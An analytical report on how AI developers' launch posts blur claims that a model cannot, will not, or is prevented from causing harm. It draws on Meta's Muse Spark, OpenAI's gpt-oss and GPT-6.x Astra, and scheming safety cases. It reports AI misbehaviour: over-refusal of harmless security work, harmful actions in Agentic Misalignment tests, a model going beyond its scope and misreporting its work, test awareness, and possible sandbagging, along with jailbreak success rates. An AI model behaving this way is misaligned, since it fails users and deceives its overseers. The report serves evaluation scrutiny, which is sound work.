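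This defence works best while a model is below the thresholds. Above them, the developer has to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour, and the rules offer little help in judging whether the evidence about behaviour is good enough. OpenAI's thresholds concern ability, but the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved.

Regulators could ask for better evidence without setting a numerical limit. They could require developers to report how often a model recognised each test as a test, what happened when the testers changed the scenario, and how the model's behaviour in tests compared with its behaviour in real use. The AI Office can already ask signatories for more samples from their evaluations, so it could make some of these comparisons itself.

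## How public statements blur the three kinds

The EU's AI Office can read a developer's full report on a model, but most people learn about a model from a launch post, a press release or a headline. These are far shorter than the technical documents behind them, and they often leave out whether the model can't cause a given harm, wouldn't cause it, or is prevented from causing it. Readers usually have to go to the technical document to find out.

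### "Safe" with no kind stated

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the model is "within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured". Those categories were chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a different reason for considering the model safe in each risk category. In chemistry and biology, Meta rated the model "high risk" without safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. The safety claim there relies on refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users, so it is mostly a claim about safeguards. In hacking, the claim relies mainly on the model's lack of skill. Muse Spark scored 65.4 percent on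 Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and solved none of the longer attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. For loss of control, Meta combines claims about ability and behaviour.

If someone switched the safeguards off, the chemical and biological claim would fail, but the hacking claim would probably still hold. Readers can't tell this from the launch post, which mentions that Meta tested the model before and after applying safeguards but not that the earlier tests led to a "high risk" rating. When a company calls a model safe, it is therefore worth asking how it rated each harm before safeguards.

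### The model and the service

Meta also writes in the launch post that Muse Spark shows "strong refusal behavior across high-risk domains such as biological and chemical weapons". On BioTIER, a refusal test, Muse Spark scored 98.0 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But according to a note under the results, Meta ran its refusal tests on "the deployed system" and reached the rival models through their APIs, which may lack some of the protections in those companies' own apps. The 98.0 percent therefore supports a claim about Meta AI but doesn't show how often the model would refuse by itself. Meta's sentence about refusal behavior does credit "system-level guardrails" alongside data filtering and training, which gives a careful reader some warning.

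For several other tests, Meta published separate figures for the model and the service.

| Test | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got help with cyber misuse | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Harmless chat questions about hacking that it refused | 11.0% | 17.6% |
| Harmless cybersecurity tasks that it refused as an agent | 4.3% | 27.2% |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 62.9% | 50.1% |

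The figures for sycophancy and for refusing harmless requests come from Meta AI's Thinking mode. Its faster Instant mode refused even more of those requests. The service was less sycophantic than the model but refused far more legitimate security work, so quoting either column as the result for "Muse Spark" would mislead some readers.

OpenAI made the opposite mistake when it described its open-weight models, in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), as "offering developers the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". The evidence is that the gpt-oss models behaved about as well as o4-mini on a set of benchmarks, which supports a propensity claim about the published version. But customers of the proprietary models also get the protections that OpenAI runs around them. In the model card, but not in the launch post, OpenAI warns that some developers "will need to implement extra safeguards"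 to match these. It adds there that the gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, so those instructions give less protection too.

Sometimes a model becomes more capable while the service becomes more restricted. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts in a test on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. The headline makes the kind of claim clear by stating that OpenAI limited the model's help because it could serve attackers.

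Readers can catch this confusion by finding out whether the testers ran the full service, the model without its filters, or a version that no longer refuses. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) found that companies rarely tested models both with and without mitigations. It found OpenAI's system card for o1 more thorough than most, while DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety evaluation.

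### A failure reported as an absence

The same review found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only after applying mitigations. A low score from such a model may only reflect refusals, so it would not justify saying that the model "cannot" help. Readers can check for this by asking how many questions the model declined and how the testers scored those refusals. Meta handled the problem well with Muse Spark by using a helpful-only version to measure the model's underlying abilities. It also left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its chemistry and biology comparison because that model refused too often. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past the refusals of the Chinese models it compared with gpt-oss.

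A model can also fail because nobody has found the right way to get it to succeed. In a second post on launch day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta wrote that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark "does not possess the level of autonomous capability needed" to escape human control. In the technical report, dated 28 April, Meta concludes more cautiously that its tests "most likely" reflect the model's true capabilities. It adds in a footnote that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make the whole set of tests look credible, and that it cannot rule this out from behaviour alone.

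The results support a modest inability claim. Muse Spark scored 15.8 on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, far below Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.0, although Meta suspects that Opus remembered some winning solutions. But on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task unnoticed, Muse Spark scored 8.8, close to Opus 4.6 at 9.2 and well above GPT-5.4 at 0.8. "We found no sign of it" would have been accurate, but "confirm" is too strong.

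Earlier claims had the same weakness. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability on at least one test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also usually didn't explain why results that often looked strong indicated safety. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out the next level of ability in AI research by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company relied on its staff survey instead.

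Replacing "cannot" with the number of failures can show whether a statement is still reassuring. Infobae reports that in one outside evaluation of GPT-6.2, no OpenAI model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. If each challenge counts as one independent trial, 15 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 18 percent. Infobae's wording is accurate, but a headline saying that GPT-6.2 "can't hack protected systems" would be inaccurate.

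### "Below the threshold" and "harmless"

OpenAI's clearest statement about gpt-oss was that even its maliciously retrained versions "were unable to reach high capability levels according to our Preparedness Framework". This is an inability claim, and it specifies both the attack and the standard. A reader who doesn't know the framework could still misunderstand "high", which in biology is OpenAI's term for a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

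A model below that level may still be able to provide a lot of relevant information. OpenAI's model card reports that all the gpt-oss versions trained not to refuse "seem to be able to synthesize biorisk-related information" for all five stages of creating a biological threat. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tried scored above 63 percent, the 80th-percentile expert score, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

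Eric Wallace, one of the OpenAI researchers who did the retraining, kept most of the conditions in a short public statement, including the test, the comparison and the threshold. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the retrained model "underperforms OpenAI o3, a model below Preparedness High capability", and is only marginally better at biology than other open-weight models. But the reassurance depends on how far o3 was below the threshold. OpenAI had written in its report on o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help. Readers of any statement that a model is below a threshold need to know what the threshold means in plain words and how close the model came.

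### Qualifiers that disappear

Other differences between an announcement and its technical document come down to a word or two.

| Announcement | Technical document |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark lacks the "autonomous capability or hazardous tendencies" that loss of control would need | It lacks the necessary "combination of capabilities and propensities" |
| Muse Spark shows "strong refusal behavior" on weapons | Attackers who adapted over several messages got the model to break Meta's general content rules in 44.6% of attempts |
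| OpenAI adopted "many" of the outside reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss | It acted on 11 out of 22 |

The first difference matters most, because a model that lacks the combination of ability and harmful tendency can still have one of the two. In the Agentic Misalignment test, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta discloses this result, considers the behaviour within acceptable limits, and notes that Meta AI does not yet let the model act as an agent in this way. But Meta's claim about loss of control then depends mainly on the model's lack of ability, so Meta would need a new argument for a more capable successor with the same tendencies.

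The University of Maryland's press release *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark has "a lower propensity to such harmful actions" than the best current models. The result comes from PropensityBench, which tests models under pressure. The university correctly describes this as a propensity, but it should have limited the claim to this test, because Muse Spark did far worse than two of its main rivals on another test, Agentic Misalignment. Readers who saw only the press release would have got a much better impression of the model than those who also saw that result.

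A similar dispute followed Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview as its "best-aligned model to date". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, replied that Anthropic could truthfully claim only "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks". A very capable model may be better at predicting what its examiners want to see. Thezvi finds that the system card mostly describes aligned behaviour without claiming that the model itself is aligned, and that Anthropic is less careful elsewhere. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said his own drafts for the card were blunter about how inadequate this kind of assurance would be for a superintelligent system.

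Comparing the announcement with the system card helps only if the card is accurate, and Redwood Research thinks that system cards overstate how reliable alignment assessments are. When a company calls a model "aligned", readers should check which situations it tested and how often the model recognised them as tests. To its credit, Meta disclosed in its launch post that Apollo Research found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before.

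Journalists and editors have even less space. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, which is a clear statement about propensity. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) adds only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so readers can't tell from it whether the model was too capable, badly behaved or poorly guarded.

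*Anthropic just released its most powerful AI model yet* (Ata, 2026), a Gulf News article on the launch of Claude Fable 5, has two versions of its headline. In the on-page version, Anthropic opened the model to the public "with new safety safeguards", which correctly identifies the kind of protection. The version prepared for sharing on social media omits the safeguards.

News reports can keep the qualifiers. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss* explains the harmful retraining and puts "high" in quotation marks to show that it is a technical term. Readers can quickly check less careful reports by taking the strongest word in the headline, such as "confirms" or "safe", and looking for the corresponding sentence in the system card.

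### How well the documents support the claims

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* checked 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmark project. Only 38.1 percent were well supported, and 20.1 percent had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

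*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for what a report should disclose about a chemical or biological test. Sixteen of the criteria had each been at least partly met by at least one company, but individual reports met fewer. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23.

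Both studies examined what companies disclosed, not how ordinary readers understood the claims, so they don't measure how often blurred wording misleads people.

### In defence of short statements

A launch post that included every condition in a report of more than 150 pages would be too long for readers to finish. Much of what critics object to is ordinary compression. Thezvi thinks that Nate Soares, another critic of "best-aligned", asked too much of Anthropic, and that Anthropic is far more careful overall than its competitors.

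Security is a better reason for leaving out details. Meta doesn't describe all its chemical and biological safeguards, because doing so would weaken them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets, though it warns that low transparency makes independent research harder. But a company can say what kind of protection it uses, such as Meta AI's filters, without revealing how it works or helping anyone get past it.

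Meta could have made the kinds of claim clear in a shorter paragraph than the one it published. For example, it could have written: "Without safeguards, Muse Spark might help people make chemical or biological weapons, so we rely on refusals, filters and monitoring. Its hacking skills are too limited to reach our threshold."

The strongest defence is that most people use the service and never handle the model. A refusal rate measured on the deployed system is the right figure for someone asking Meta AI about chemistry, but not for a regulator worried about stolen weights or a business building its own product on the model. Meta's report covers only a service without an API, and Meta promises further reports if it releases the model in substantially different settings. But Meta also announced a private API preview for selected users in its launch post, and those users can't assume that the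 "safe margins" apply to them.

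## Labelling claims by kind: proposals and practice

Meta could have added a few words to its launch post to say which kind of claim it was making about each risk. Specialists already do something similar when they write safety cases for one another. A search of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no proposal to label public statements by kind and no developer that does so. The search did not cover company websites or news reports, so someone may have suggested it there.

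### Notation and titles

Many AI safety cases use a notation called *claims, arguments, evidence* (CAE). Lee and colleagues describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, evidence as something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a beginner break into a company's network. The evidence might be the model's failures on a set of hacking challenges, and the argument would be that a model able to give such help would have solved at least some of them.

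The notation would work just as well for a claim that the model refuses such requests, or that a filter blocks them, because it shows what supports a claim but not which of the three kinds the claim is. The same is true of Goal Structuring Notation, an older alternative. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that notation. An aircraft has no inclinations, so its safety case doesn't need to separate what it can do from what it would do.

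AI researchers usually name the kind of claim in the title. Goemans and colleagues wrote a "cyber inability" template, and researchers at AISI have published a sketch of a "control" safety case. A title works less well as a label when a case combines several arguments, as the cyber template does by including monitoring and withdrawal as fallbacks.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, gave each argument within a case its own name. By scheming they mean that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

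*P*(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = *P*(can scheme) × *P*(will scheme | can scheme) × *P*(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

They don't expect developers to put reliable numbers on these. The formula is a way to organise the reasoning, and each named argument is a reason to think one factor is low.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Factor it lowers | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
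| Scheming inability | The model lacks the reasoning and the awareness of its situation that scheming needs | Can scheme | Inability |
| Harm inability | A scheming model couldn't cause the outcome even if nobody tried to stop it | Unacceptable outcome | Inability |
| Harm control | The developer's control measures would stop a model that was trying to get round them | Unacceptable outcome | Safeguard |
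| Alignment (supporting only) | Tests would catch scheming before release, or training is unlikely to produce it | Will scheme | Propensity |

Two of these are inability claims, but they concern different abilities. A model could be good at hiding its aims and still be too poor at hacking or biology to do much damage. A label of "inability" therefore also has to name the ability. The last factor is also ambiguous, since it can be low because the model is weak or because the developer guards it well. Only the first reason would still hold if a thief copied the weights.

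Balesni and colleagues allowed alignment only a supporting role because they considered the science too immature for it to be the main argument. Anthropic's risk reports now give it a much larger role. Anthropic also numbers its claims, so a reviewer can accept some and dispute others, as METR did. However, Anthropic doesn't say which kind each claim is.

### A taxonomy from 112 studies

Lee and colleagues tried to classify all the claims that AI safety cases make. They started with more than 3,000 search results and ended with 112 studies available by August 2025. Their three groups are:

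- **Assertion-based claims**, that a system is safe outright or at least as safe as another system.
- **Constraint-based claims**, that a system is safe within stated limits, for example when authorised employees use it on internal text.
- **Capability-based claims**, that a system is safe because of limits on what it can do. The limits may come from its design, such as having no internet connection, or from the model itself.

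A claim that a model is as safe as its predecessor could rest on inability, propensity or safeguards, so readers often can't tell from this grouping which kind of evidence to ask for. The last group comes closest, because it separates limits from design, such as a filter that enforces a refusal, from limits from the model itself, such as a refusal produced by training. Asking whether a claim holds with the safeguards off makes the same division.

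However, the taxonomy does not classify claims by whether they would survive somebody's best efforts to draw out the harm. The example of an argument from the model's own limits combines the claim that the system can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it with the claim that safety training makes it refuse in the scenarios tested. Retraining could make the second false while the first remained true.

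The review also found three common weaknesses. Many safety cases include the claim that a system is "no worse than" another without showing that the other system was safe or setting a numerical limit. Many lack information on how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, or how much it covers. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring and action after release. Nearly all 112 studies are academic papers, so these findings describe how researchers write safety cases better than how companies write internal documents. Lee and colleagues also had to infer the category of some studies that didn't use their terms.

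### Standards for reporting the evidence

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) started with the evidence. They drew up its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Some are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

None of the criteria requires a developer to state which kind of claim it is making, but several would help a reader work it out. Under the criteria, the developer should report which version of the model it tested and which safety mitigations were active. It should state in advance what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what finding would show that its overall conclusion was wrong. If some details are too sensitive to publish, it can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

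*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined three reports and found that none gave concrete conditions that would overturn its own conclusions or fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's ability.

Such details can change what a result means. OpenAI gave o3 a version of a virology test with a single right answer per question, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. From the first result alone, a reader might have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, but OpenAI's report didn't explain that the easier version might have reached its ceiling.

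A developer could meet every criterion and still have run a poor test, because McCaslin and colleagues assess only the reporting.

### Labels for scientific papers

The closest proposal to a label for safety claims is *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by four Oxford researchers (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require papers that call an advanced model safe enough to list each such claim in a "claim inventory". Each entry would state which version of the model was tested, in what environment, with which surrounding components, and how uncertain the result is. Eventually, each accepted paper would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim".

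These labels classify claims by who can check the evidence. A "Restricted Claim", whose evidence even confidential reviewers can't see, could not justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold. But a refusal rate, which supports a propensity claim, and a failed attempt to get weapons advice out of a model, which supports an inability claim, could both be labelled "Publicly Reproducible".

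An invented submission in the paper shows how labelling claims by kind could help. Its title credits refusal training with keeping a model's help with weapons below a critical threshold. According to its scope statement, however, the testers used a version with relaxed refusals and all other safety measures disabled. If that version stayed below the threshold, the result is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but it doesn't show that refusal training made the difference. Having to label the claim "inability" or "propensity" would have given the submission's writers a chance to notice this.

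The proposal covers conference papers, and the conference would phase it in over three years. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the objection that companies could publish elsewhere. They reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. This is a fair answer for research papers, but companies don't need a reviewer's approval for a launch post or a system card.

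### Objections and replies

Some safety-case engineers think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York make this argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model, so developers come close to arguing that it is safe because they looked for problems and didn't find any. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the case.

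They also object to how AI researchers use the notation. In the cyber inability template, for example, evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, with no argument in between. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. But they accept that the testing methods are rigorous and could form part of a proper safety case.

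A defender of the AI approach can reply that developers don't design a model's abilities line by line but discover many of them after training, as Lee and colleagues point out. Tests of the finished model therefore have to carry more weight than they do for an aircraft. This explains the emphasis on testing but doesn't excuse leaving out earlier decisions, such as what to filter from the training data.

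The York alternative sorts the measures against each danger by whether they apply during development, during deployment or after release. This would fix the neglect of earlier decisions, but it doesn't identify which kind of claim each measure supports. Data filtering and refusal training both happen during development, but filtering supports an inability claim and refusal training supports a propensity claim. A safety case could record both the stage of each measure and the kind of claim it supports.

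Another worry is motivated reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, which developers collect throughout the project. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 report with the robber and the diamond, says that safety cases have improved his understanding, for example by making him think about failures too rare to appear in tests.

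Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. They also note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. There is even less evidence about labels. A one-word label could add to the false assurance, since "inability" sounds more certain than a model's failure on a few tests can justify. To reduce that danger, the label should state what would prove it wrong.

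Finally, the categories overlap. Developers can deal with this as Balesni and colleagues did, by labelling each argument separately instead of giving the conclusion a single label.

### A sample label

In August 2025 OpenAI claimed that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High threshold in biology even after harmful retraining. The label below describes that claim, but OpenAI did not write it. The right-hand column shows which fields come from published proposals and which are this report's own suggestions.

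| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Even after harmful retraining, the model does not reach High capability in biology | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Kind | Inability | Suggested here |
| What it covers | The weights, including copies that other people retrain | Partly from Vishwarupe and colleagues, who ask which version the authors tested; the choice between weights, model and service is suggested here |
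| Protections active in the test | None; OpenAI had trained the refusals away | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Conditions | An attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Evidence | On four main biology tests, about level with o3 on one and behind it on the others; OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High | McCaslin and colleagues |
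| Result that would have counted as High | Not published | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Outside check | METR reviewed the method before release; OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations | Lee and colleagues, who want safety cases to state how independent the evidence is |
| What would invalidate it | A retrained copy that reaches High; better tools or training methods; an attacker with more resources; evidence that o3 was High after all | McCaslin and colleagues, with additions from the proposal described below |

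The entries in the last row are inferences from how OpenAI built its argument. The row for the High threshold has no figure, a gap METR complained about.

"What it covers" can take three values. A claim covers the weights if it holds for any copy, including a retrained one. It covers the model if it holds for the released version unchanged, and the service if it holds only where the developer runs the system. Inability claims normally cover the weights, propensity claims the model, and safeguard claims the service, so readers can check the two new fields against each other. If a company writes "inability" but says that the claim covers only its service, it has probably described a restriction on the model.

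If OpenAI had relied on the model's refusal rate instead, the kind would be "propensity", the claim would cover only the published version, and retraining by anyone else would go in the last row. The claim would already be invalid for the copies that people have since published without refusals.

For the last row, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, suggests labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date, and a list of what the evidence depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. For example, better software for running agents would reopen a claim about hacking but might leave a test of biological knowledge valid. Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

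A launch post could shorten the label to something like "This is an inability claim about biology. It covers the published weights, and we tested it by retraining the model to cause harm. We have not published the threshold."
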